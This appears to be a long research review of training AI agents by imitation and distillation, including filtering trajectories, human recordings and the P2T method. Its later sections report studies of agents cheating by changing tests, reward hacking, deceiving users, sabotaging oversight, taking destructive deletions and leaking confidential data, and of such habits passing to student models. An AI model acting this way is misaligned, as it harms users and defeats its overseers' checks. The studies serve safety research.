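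The equivalence also helps explain why imitation and RL scored so similarly in Li, Shi and colleagues' experiment on terminal tasks. The student copied successful trajectories from models in its own family, which is close to a single round of expert iteration.

Qin and Springenberg propose a way to learn more from a fixed set of successes. As training proceeds, they give more weight, up to a limit, to recordings that the student has become more likely to produce. In the lever example, this leads to the perfect policy. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained this way on 1,000 worked solutions scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. The difference is three problems out of 30, so it could easily be luck.

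### Whether filtering produces a better student

When the recordings come from a teacher, only experiments can show how much filtering for success adds. Shen and colleagues tested this in the most detail, for SERA. Its students learned about as well from attempts that had no overlap with the teacher's original change as from attempts that matched it completely.

Two levels of partial overlap and the teacher's first attempts, which had no earlier change to match, gave similar results at every dataset size, up to 7,400 recordings. The scores differed by at most 2.9 points, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With three runs per condition, a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

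The experiment also measures consistency more than correctness. A complete match means the teacher made the same change twice, and nobody had tested whether that change was right. An attempt with no overlap might still be a good fix written differently.

With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, increasing the number of unverified recordings from 16,000 to 25,000 still raised the student's score, from 47.1% to 49.5%, but there was no verified set of that size for comparison. Shen and colleagues suspect that correct code may matter more once students have the basic skills they can also learn from failed attempts.

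Tao and colleagues studied the filter using real test results while building SWE-Lego. A student trained on 14,600 attempts that passed the tests resolved 40.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Removing about 500 poor attempts, including some in which the agent had cheated by changing the tests, raised this to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 attempts in which the agent opened the right files but failed to fix the bug raised it further, to 42.2%.

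Both gains are about the size of normal variation between runs, and the second may come simply from having more data. The researchers also selected the failed attempts for partial success, using only those in which the agent found every file in the known correct fix.

Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison on terminal tasks by training a student on either all of the teacher's attempts or only those that passed. Some tasks involved one codebase, while others required the agent to study a second codebase and adapt something from it. The table shows the student's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training, with the number of recordings in brackets. The student scored 46.2% before training.

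| Tasks | Teacher's success rate | Trained on all attempts | Trained on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codebase | 72.3% | 56.0% (35,100) | 56.4% (25,400) |
| Two codebases | 49.2% | 53.2% (7,100) | 55.4% (3,500) |

The filter made no real difference on the easier tasks and may have helped on the harder ones, although scores varied by two to three points between runs. Even the unfiltered recordings of the harder tasks, about half of which were failures, raised the student's score by seven points. The comparison also understates the benefit of filtering because the filtered sets are smaller. In a separate test, halving the number of unfiltered recordings of one-codebase tasks lowered the score from 56.0% to 53.2%.

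### When filtering hurts and when it helps

In a larger experiment, filtering lowered the score. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% after training on all attempts at a set of synthetic tasks, 6.7% after training on the 104,603 attempts that ran to completion, and 5.1% after training on the 83,448 that succeeded. The filters discarded more than half of the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of failures. Most of the drop came from removing unfinished attempts, and the further drop from removing completed failures is within the noise.

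*Terminal-World* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing the effect of removing failed attempts with that of reducing the data generally. Removing the failures hurt more, perhaps because they cover harder tasks and show the agent correcting its errors. Training the student to avoid the failed attempts hurt even more than leaving them out. GRPO also penalises failures, but they are the student's own attempts. A competent teacher's failed attempt probably contains many good actions, and penalising the whole attempt makes the student less likely to take those actions too.

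Filtering clearly helped in other cases. In *Dockerless* (2026), agents attempted bug fixes without a working installation of each project. Training on all 16,000 attempts did not improve the starting model, which was already strong. A learned checker then picked the 4,000 attempts it rated best. Training on these gave 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for 4,000 random attempts, and the gap was more than three points on each of two other benchmarks. The checker was still selecting attempts by their estimated outcome, even though it ran no tests.

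The effect can be much larger when the recordings vary widely in quality. Qin and Springenberg report that, for simulated robots learning from recordings of an RL training run, copying only the highest-scoring tenth of the recordings instead of all of them raised a hopping robot's score from 18.1 to 75.9 and a walking robot's from 26.0 to 62.5. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) also found that agents that do machine learning research did better with a smaller, cleaner set of recordings than with a larger set chosen with a looser quality threshold.

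These results make sense if filtering helps more when the failures are worse and the student has less left to learn. A capable teacher's failed attempt may be sensible work with a mistake near the end, and a weak student can learn a lot from it. A strong student already knows how to search a codebase and run tests, so it gains less from the sensible work and is more likely to get worse by copying the mistake. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying the student's ability while keeping the recordings fixed.

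### Filtering by how the agent worked

Some developers now select trajectories by the quality of the work instead of the final result. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successes can remove the failed installations and dead ends that an agent would learn to recover from. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a reviewing model checks whether the agent in each trajectory responded to evidence from its environment. The model rejects attempts that repeat useless actions or rely on leaked answers, even successful ones, and can keep failures that are instructive.

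There is some evidence that filtering recordings by behaviour works better than filtering them by outcome alone. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trains agents to fine-tune other language models. An agent trained on recordings filtered by behaviour scored 30.7 overall, compared with 26.1 for one trained on recordings filtered by outcome. The outcome-filtered agent improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for the other agent, but in two settings it never completed a successful training run.

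Test results can also improve a recording while the teacher is still making it. In the longer sessions that Wu and colleagues generated, tests ran after each request, and a simulated user told the teacher what wasn't working. About 70% of the sessions they kept include a failure that the teacher then repaired. When they left out these checks, the student's score on long sessions fell from 21.0% to 18.8%. If a developer stops filtering but still gives the teacher this kind of feedback, outcomes still influence the data.

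### What an unfiltered dataset leaves in place

A developer with a competent teacher and a fairly weak student can probably skip selecting trajectories by outcome and lose little performance. That would meet the stricter sense of "without outcome rewards", in which nobody rewards the student or uses results to choose its data. *Dockerless* suggests that a strong student would lose more, since the model in that paper learned nothing useful from unfiltered recordings.

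It wouldn't meet the strictest definition, which requires that the teacher also learned without outcome rewards. SERA's teacher got some of its coding skill from RL with test-based rewards, which may be why the filter was unnecessary. If a teacher already fixes many of the bugs it is given and works sensibly on the rest, a filter has little to remove.

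## Whether recordings of people can replace recordings of models

An agent trained on recordings of people, with no recordings selected by outcome, would meet even the strictest definition of training without outcome rewards. People also learn from results, as when a programmer's code fails and they work out why, but no AI developer set those rewards. The practical questions are how skilled an agent can become this way and how much the recordings would cost.

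There is little published evidence on coding agents that learned only from recordings of programmers. The best evidence comes from games and from agents that operate a desktop computer.

### Two games learned from human play

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which a player makes thousands of decisions in about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, an agent that learned the game first by imitation and then by RL. It imitated 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then another 16,000 games, all wins by players rated above 6,200. The second step is rejection sampling because it uses outcomes to select games, so the imitator was trained "without outcome rewards" only in the weakest sense.

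On the game's public server, the imitator reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The researchers then ran RL for 44 days, rewarding wins. The three final agents, one for each side a player can choose, were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of players. By the server's rating formula, the imitator would win fewer than one in 10,000 games against an agent at that level.

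The imitator was barely better than the weakest players in its data, who were rated about 3,500. This may be partly because the researchers wanted it to play in many different styles so that RL had more to build on. A team that wanted the strongest possible imitator might have done better, but it would have had to close a gap of more than 2,000 points.

RL depended just as much on the human games. In a smaller experiment, which used a single map and a different rating scale, the researchers varied how much the agent learned from people.

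| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

RL without human games produced a player weaker than the easiest opponent that comes with the game, which was rated 418. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the agent has up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and finds out whether it won only after thousands of steps. An agent that starts without human games therefore has almost no chance of finding a good strategy.

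*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result in the building game Minecraft, using recordings that nobody had selected by outcome. The researchers wanted to use online videos of people playing, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. So they recorded contractors' screens, keys and mouse movements for about 2,000 hours and trained a model to infer the actions from the video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the model also receives the video that follows the action. The researchers used this model to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model to imitate the players.

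The imitator learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks. It also made crafting tables, which players need for most tools, but averaged only 0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training to imitate recordings of contractors building houses, it could also make stone tools, a task that takes a skilled player about 2.3 minutes, or 2,800 actions.

The researchers then used RL to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. They rewarded it for each item it obtained along the way. The agent practised for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or about 25 years of play.

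| Item | Agent after RL, share of episodes | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started RL with no imitation never learned to collect wood reliably. An agent that started from the first imitator got stuck before it could smelt iron, and it got past that point only after extra imitation of videos about the early part of the game.

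In both games, imitating people produced a mediocre player, RL alone produced almost nothing, and the two together produced a very good player. Language models start with far more knowledge than these agents had, so either method alone might work better on them. But these results don't support the idea that human recordings make RL unnecessary.

### People using their own computers

For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing ordinary computer tasks. They hired people through crowd-work platforms and annotation companies and gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites. Each person installed a program that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and a structured description of what was on the screen. The dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

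The raw recordings needed a lot of processing. One task can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so the researchers merged these into actions such as "click here" or "type this text". They also had to choose which image of the screen the agent would see before each click. An image from the moment of the click would give away the answer by showing the pointer already over the right button, so they used an image from before the mouse started moving.

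The main test was OSWorld, a benchmark that scores an agent by whether it completes each of 369 computer tasks. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings of screens and actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks.

Scores rose sharply when the researchers added written reasoning to each step. With a similar number of recordings, a 7-billion-parameter model then reached 18.5%, although other changes to the training may explain part of the difference. Larger models trained on more data improved even more on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 3.9% to 34.8%, and a 72-billion-parameter model from 5.0% to 45.0%. All of these gains came from SFT, with no RL on the student models.

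But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, not the people in the recordings. It saw the task, the screens and the action the person took before writing. It also judged whether each step was correct, and the researchers left the steps it rejected out of the loss. The largest model also learned from 8,000 recordings of an agent built on OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are both reasoning models, which developers usually train with RL. So some of the students' skill came from outcome rewards, much as it did for students of the model teachers described earlier.

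The 45.0% was the best score for an open-weight model in the researchers' comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, had already scored 61.4%. We can't tell how much of that lead came from RL, because closed models' training methods are mostly secret.

When Wang and colleagues raised the step limit from 50 to 100, the score of their largest imitation-trained model rose only from 44.9% to 45.0%. They note that most of the tasks take fewer than 50 steps, but also that current models often fail to detect their mistakes and waste the extra steps repeating themselves.

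### Actions without reasons

The low score without reasoning fits Shen and colleagues' finding that training on a teacher model's commands alone did not improve their student model. The problem is worse with human recordings because nobody wrote down the reasoning.

People also act on things they know that appear nowhere in the recording. Let $z$ stand for this hidden knowledge and $h$ for the recorded history. A student that sees only $h$ can at best learn the average

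$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid h, z)$$

where $\pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid h, z)$ is the probability that a person who knows $z$ takes action $a$. Suppose an office worker has to open one of four similar spreadsheets and knows which one because a colleague mentioned it at lunch. If each of the four is the right one equally often, the student learns to open each a quarter of the time. The worker is always right, but the student is right only a quarter of the time. If a task contains five such choices, the student gets them all right about once in 1,000 attempts. More recordings won't help, because the information isn't in them.

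The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for plain imitation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the student has access to everything the teacher's decisions depend on. A model teacher in the same scaffold usually meets that condition, because all its information about the task is in its context.

Written reasoning can supply some of what is missing, but a model that writes it afterwards can only guess why the person took each step. In the spreadsheet example, it might invent a reason for opening the second file, and the student would learn to make up reasons too. A developer could instead ask people to explain each step aloud as they work. This would slow them down and raise the cost, but it would record their actual reasons and keep RL-trained models out of the data.

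### Recording employees and contractors

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work applications and websites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2026). Meta said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

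Meta wanted the employee data to fill a fairly narrow gap in what its models could do, not to replace its other training methods. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that AI models were already very good at technical skills like coding but still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that, in the week recording began, Meta announced it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

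Meta later let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. In June, an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still suspended in September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta hasn't said whether it trained a model on the recordings, and Token Runner found that published accounts contradict each other. The public has therefore learned a lot from the programme about objections to workplace recording, but nothing about how well such recording works.

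Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a different approach, in which OpenAI has contractors upload work from past or current jobs, with the original request, after removing private information. This material is easier to collect than a recording, but it shows only what the person was asked for and what they delivered. It would be more useful for writing realistic tasks and judging an agent's results than for showing an agent how to work.

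### What human recordings cost and leave out

Recording experts is expensive. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. At that rate, 25,000 one-hour recordings, about as many as SERA's final version used, would cost $3.75 million. Shen and colleagues estimated that the whole SERA method could match a strong open-weight coding model for about $9,000. For tasks that take a person a week, even 1,000 recordings would cost $6 million.

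A large AI company could afford these sums, but a small team could not. Mercor, a platform that hires experts to train AI, says it pays them more than $2 million a day. But Token Runner describes the typical work in this market as writing tasks and grading answers. Developers need that work for RL, so much of the money spent on human expertise may go towards better rewards instead of recordings to imitate.

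Existing video could make imitation cheaper. Baker and colleagues estimate that paying contractors to record as much play as they found online would have cost millions of dollars. About $2,000 of contractor recordings would have been enough to train the model that inferred the key presses. They suggest that the same method could work for computer use, since people have published many videos of it. Those videos would still rarely show professional work that takes days.

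People also use different tools from most coding agents. A programmer might click through a graphical editor, accept an automatic completion and glance at a second screen, while an agent types commands and reads text. A developer can translate the human actions into commands, but the recording no longer shows exactly what the person did or saw. Alternatively, the agent can use a mouse and keyboard, as in *OpenCUA* and Minecraft, but this makes any later RL harder. In Minecraft, for example, an agent has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to collect one piece of wood. If it presses the button at random half the time, it will succeed about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

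Finally, most human work leaves no record of its mistakes. A public code repository keeps the finished fix but not the hour the programmer spent looking in the wrong file. Even when researchers record people, they often ask for demonstrations without mistakes. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because a student model that never sees a mistake can't learn to notice one. They kept the mistakes in the history and had Claude describe what had gone wrong, so the student could learn from the correction without copying the error.

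### Rebuilding the work from the finished fix

Few people have recorded themselves fixing bugs, but millions of finished fixes are public. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) presents P2T, a method that uses these fixes to guide a model teacher. If the teacher were simply shown the fix, it might go straight to the right line with no visible reason, and a student trained on the recording would learn to make similar unjustified leaps. P2T avoids this in two stages.

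In the first stage, models turn the known fix into a map of what someone would have to find out or do to write it. For the prime-number bug, the map might include running the script and seeing 4, 6, 8 and 9 in the output, reading the loop and noticing that it stops too early, then making the edit and running the script again. Each item lists the action that would reveal it and the items that must come first. A typical map has 18 items.

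In the second stage, the teacher works on the bug without seeing the fix or the map.

1. It writes several possible continuations of ten steps each.
2. A separate process, which can see the map, may rewrite one step of a continuation to steer it towards the next item. The teacher then redoes the steps that follow.
3. Automatic checks reject a rewritten step if it mentions a file or function that hasn't come up yet, or draws a conclusion that the evidence so far doesn't support.
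4. The process picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half, and starts again from there.

The progress of step $t$ is

$$\text{Prog}_t = \frac{\text{items newly established at step } t}{\text{items that were ready to be established}}$$

A step scores 0.25 if four items are ready and the agent finds one. It scores zero if it establishes any item too early, for example if the agent edits the loop before finding out what is wrong with it. When the teacher finishes, the researchers run the tests and discard the recording if the fix fails.

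The experiment compared P2T on about 1,800 real bugs with ordinary rejection sampling on 2,126 bugs from the same collection. The table shows a 32-billion-parameter student's scores on SWE-bench Verified with each of two teachers.

| Training recordings | Teacher: Qwen3-Coder-480B | Teacher: GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 39.6% | 38.4% |
| Same, with SWE-Lego's error masking | 40.6% | 38.8% |
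| P2T, same number of recordings | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| P2T, all recordings | 50.4% | 49.0% |

With the first teacher, P2T gained 10.8 points over rejection sampling. The gain fell to 2.8 points when both students trained on the same number of recordings, and the equivalent gain with the second teacher was 0.8. These smaller gains could be partly noise, though a 14-billion-parameter student showed similar ones. Most of the improvement came from having more recordings, especially of hard bugs. Without guidance, the two teachers never produced a passing fix for 70% and 65% of the bugs, so rejection sampling produced no recordings for those bugs. Giving the teacher four times as many additional attempts didn't close the gap.

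Removing the checks on rewritten steps lowered the student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%, which suggests that the student picks up bad habits from recordings with unexplained leaps.

P2T doesn't meet the stricter senses of "without outcome rewards", since both teachers come from developers that use RL and it still uses tests to choose which recordings to keep. But it shows that finished human work can guide a teacher through problems it couldn't solve alone, in addition to supplying tests. This guidance eases the shortage of successful recordings on hard tasks.

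The same approach might work with a teacher that hasn't been through RL. Such a teacher would probably fail to fix most hard bugs on its own, but the teachers here also failed on most of them. Giving a model the whole map raised its success rate from about a third to more than 94%, although the map includes the edits, which reveal much of the answer. A developer could try P2T with a model from before RL, judge the results against the known fix instead of with tests, and see how well a student learns from the recordings. The models that build the map and check the steps would also have to be free of RL, and they may be harder to replace than the teacher.

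## Whether an imitator takes on the habits that outcome rewards gave its teacher

Many of the teachers that developers copy learned from outcome rewards, so their students may pick up any bad habits those rewards encouraged. This matters to researchers who favour imitation because they think it is safer. Imitation pushes a model towards what its teacher would do, rather than towards whatever scores well, which can include cheating.

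### The safety argument for imitation

*Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so if the user would never scheme to take over the world, the copycat won't either.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to very advanced systems. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people very poorly, and training makes such poor imitation less likely.

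Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, one of which is that an advanced imitator might contain a part that decides what to think about in order to predict people well, and that this part might try to control the world to make its predictions more accurate. They reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation behind a prediction, so the simplest theory it could form is that they affect nothing else, and it would have no reason to try to control the world. The blog post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a related worry that, because people plan, a good imitator of people probably has to learn something like planning and could end up with a planning process of its own.

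Christiano himself thinks the copycat idea is seriously flawed, because a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person would. Knocking them over matches the person's behaviour 5% of the time and slow stacking never does, so by many measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. A small student copying a much larger teacher has the same problem, so we can't assume it will do only what its teacher would.

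An imitator that can ask for help has a stronger guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to consult the demonstrator. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the method limits how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. Requests for help also soon become rare. But nobody can run the method exactly as described, and an ordinary SFT student can't ask for help.

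Many developers follow imitation with RL and penalise the model for moving away from the imitator, partly to keep its behaviour acceptable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may not work. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take. If it correctly gave a harmful action zero probability, the penalty for taking that action would be infinite, but if it gives the action a probability of 1%, an RL agent that always takes it incurs a one-off penalty of only about 4.6.

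Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers an idealised imitator that considers every possible explanation of its data and favours simple ones. An RL agent penalised for departing from this imitator can behave normally until something unprecedented happens, then switch to pursuing reward almost perfectly. The total penalty depends mainly on how complicated the switch is to describe, and doesn't grow with the number of actions that follow. More demonstrations help only very slowly. The researchers also trained a real language model with RL and found that it exploited the probability the imitator still gave to simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

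On-policy distillation also weakens the argument, because a student can exploit its teacher's scores, as happened in the failed run by Cui and colleagues. They saw a similar failure with two other teachers.

### When the demonstrator learned from rewards

Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on facts about people. If the teacher is a model, the same reasoning implies only that the student will act like that model. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026), which presents a way to distil mathematical skill from an RL-trained teacher, warns that the student also picks up any errors that RL introduced. Its method pushes the student beyond the teacher, so it could amplify those errors. The paper does not measure either effect.

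RL can produce bad habits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two copies of an OpenAI model trained on the same kind of programming tasks, one with a stricter grader. The copy with the weaker grader learned to exploit it (reward hacking). During training, it also became more likely to deceive users about its tools and to sabotage oversight, while the other copy became less likely to do either.

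But RL doesn't always teach a model to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. After RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, two models cheated less on the bug-fixing version of this test. On another version, one model's cheating rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%. When the researchers instead used RL on tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on, those two rates reached 52% and 13%. So how much a teacher cheats depends a lot on how well its developer removed ways to cheat from its training tasks. A student's developer can also test the teacher for cheating before copying it.

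### Habits that are visible in the recordings

Tao and colleagues could see one bad habit in SWE-Lego's teacher, which sometimes looked up fixes in a project's version history. For real bugs, they removed the history after the date of the bug report. For planted bugs, they removed the whole history because the older versions contained the correct code.

This removed the answers from the recordings, but it may not have removed the habit of looking for them. The larger student solved 25 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified when the version history was left in. Presumably it sometimes found the fix there, even though its training recordings contained no successful lookups. It could have copied a general habit of checking the history or had that habit before SFT. To find out which, the researchers would need to run the same test on the original model and on a student trained on the uncleaned recordings.

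Students also copy harmless working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by breaking their trajectories into actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing. The agents' habits were distinctive enough for a classifier to match a new trajectory to the right agent 85.7% of the time. One of the ten agents was the larger SWE-smith student, which had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The habit that most distinguished both student and teacher from the other agents was creating a file and immediately running a test.

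Oderinwale measured how much two agents' mixes of actions differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no actions in common. The divergence was 0.25 between student and teacher, 0.52 between different generations of the same model family, and 0.53 between the same model in two different scaffolds. The student and teacher ran in the same scaffold, which probably explains some of their similarity. The comparison leaves out the student's base model, so we don't know how much imitation changed it. Still, the student seems to have learned a way of working as well as a set of fixes, and it could presumably learn a bad way of working too.

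### Habits that pass through clean recordings

A developer can search recordings for cheating and delete it, but some traits pass to a student through data that shows no sign of them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the original experiments, student models picked up a teacher's preferences by training only on lists of numbers the teacher had written, mainly when the two shared a base model.

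Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether this happens with agents.

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as removing an account that posts spam. This gave the teacher a strong bias towards deletion.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing a report.
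3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean".
4. A fresh copy of the original model trained only on the plans that remained.
5. The researchers gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. To find out how much of this came from the teacher's bias, the researchers trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one, such as archiving a file.

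They also ran a more realistic test in which the agent had up to eight turns, could look things up first, and saw the results of its actions.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Runs in which it destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
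| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the effect in the single-plan test came from a planning style unrelated to deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and students that copied this style sometimes committed to a destructive one. When the agents could investigate before acting, both control students started with a destructive action about as rarely as the original model. The biased teacher's student still did so about 20 points more often than either control student.

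The effect varied greatly between training runs. The three runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Averages also rose when the teacher and student had different sizes or came from different model families, though one Qwen student of a Llama teacher was less destructive than it was before training. Students usually obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

The results were much weaker on Terminal-Bench, where the planted habit was giving every user full access to a file. The researchers rewrote all such commands in the teacher's recordings. The student still gave full access first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, compared with none for the original model. They ran this test only once and say they can't distinguish the result from noise.

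The researchers couldn't find what carries the bias. A second model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed only one of 1,200, but the student still picked up the bias. The first filter had discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of tasks that remained may have given the student information about the bias.

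The teacher learned this bias through SFT on examples chosen to create it, not through RL. The experiment therefore shows that a strong habit can get past a filter, but not whether habits learned from outcome rewards do so, or how often. Such habits may also be more selective. For example, an agent might cheat only when it is stuck. The researchers trained one teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of that behaviour. But this teacher had learned its habit less strongly, so the result is only weakly reassuring.

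*Beyond Owls* (2026) studied a habit closer to those that outcome rewards produce. The researchers steered a Qwen model to cheat at chess by maximising a reward. The reward was higher for more serious cheating and for winning, which was possible only by cheating. Three copies of the original model then learned from number sequences that the cheating version had written. The copies cheated or tried to in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% of games, while control models showed no increase. But the researchers rewarded cheating deliberately, whereas developers usually reward it by accident. The copies also learned from the cheating model's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than ordinary recordings.

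Ordinary correct answers can also pass on a teacher's traits. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. They then tested the students on workplace decisions. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher, and 28.1% after learning from the other.

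The two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of the tokens in the answers. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of training, the gap between the Granite students shrank from 23 points to under 10. On-policy distillation also transmitted the trait, without any text written by the teacher. But with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker and hardly appeared in the Granite student.

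Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives during GRPO. So choosing RL avoids this problem only if the reward comes from something like a test suite instead of another model.

These results show that reading the recordings is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A developer also needs to test how the teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, as Dang, Xie and Younis recommend.

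### Safety lost through harmless recordings

A student can become less safe even if its teacher has no bad habits to pass on. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or programming, then tested them on ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows results for four of the models before and after training.

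| Model and type of work | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, programming | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

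Some of the extra harm comes from greater skill. The Qwen model refused more often after training but still completed four times as many harmful tasks as before, probably because it had become better at using a browser. The Llama and Gemini models, unlike Qwen, also became much less willing to refuse.

Hahm and colleagues trace this partly to the first few words of a response. Before training, every refusal by the Llama model in the web test began with "I cannot". Training made it much more likely to begin with the first step of the task instead. When the researchers forced its responses to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell by more than half. Using an automatic search, they found other openings that greatly increased refusals while only slightly reducing performance on ordinary tasks.

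Recordings of people could cause the same loss, since people doing ordinary work rarely have to refuse anything. The study didn't include RL on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards would have been safer.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) distinguishes the effect of a badly behaved teacher from the effect of training on harmless trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 agent trajectories that included harmful actions, such as slowing down another program without permission. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a test scenario, up from 4.6%. When Dixit had the harmful actions removed before training, the rate was 24.6%. It was 15.5% after training on trajectories that were harmless from the start, and 7.3% after training on a public tool-use dataset.

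Recordings with a harmful origin did more damage than harmless ones, even after cleaning, though the harmless ones also did some. But the teacher's bad behavior came from its instructions, not from RL. The leaking rates also come from a single scenario, and the trained models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

### Cheating in the teacher and in the student

Models can learn reward hacking from examples. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of gaming a flawed score in low-stakes tasks. Dixit places this work in a line of research in which narrow training leads to seemingly unrelated misbehaviour. But most of the demonstrations in the 2025 study were designed to show cheating, whereas a teacher trained with outcome rewards might cheat only occasionally.

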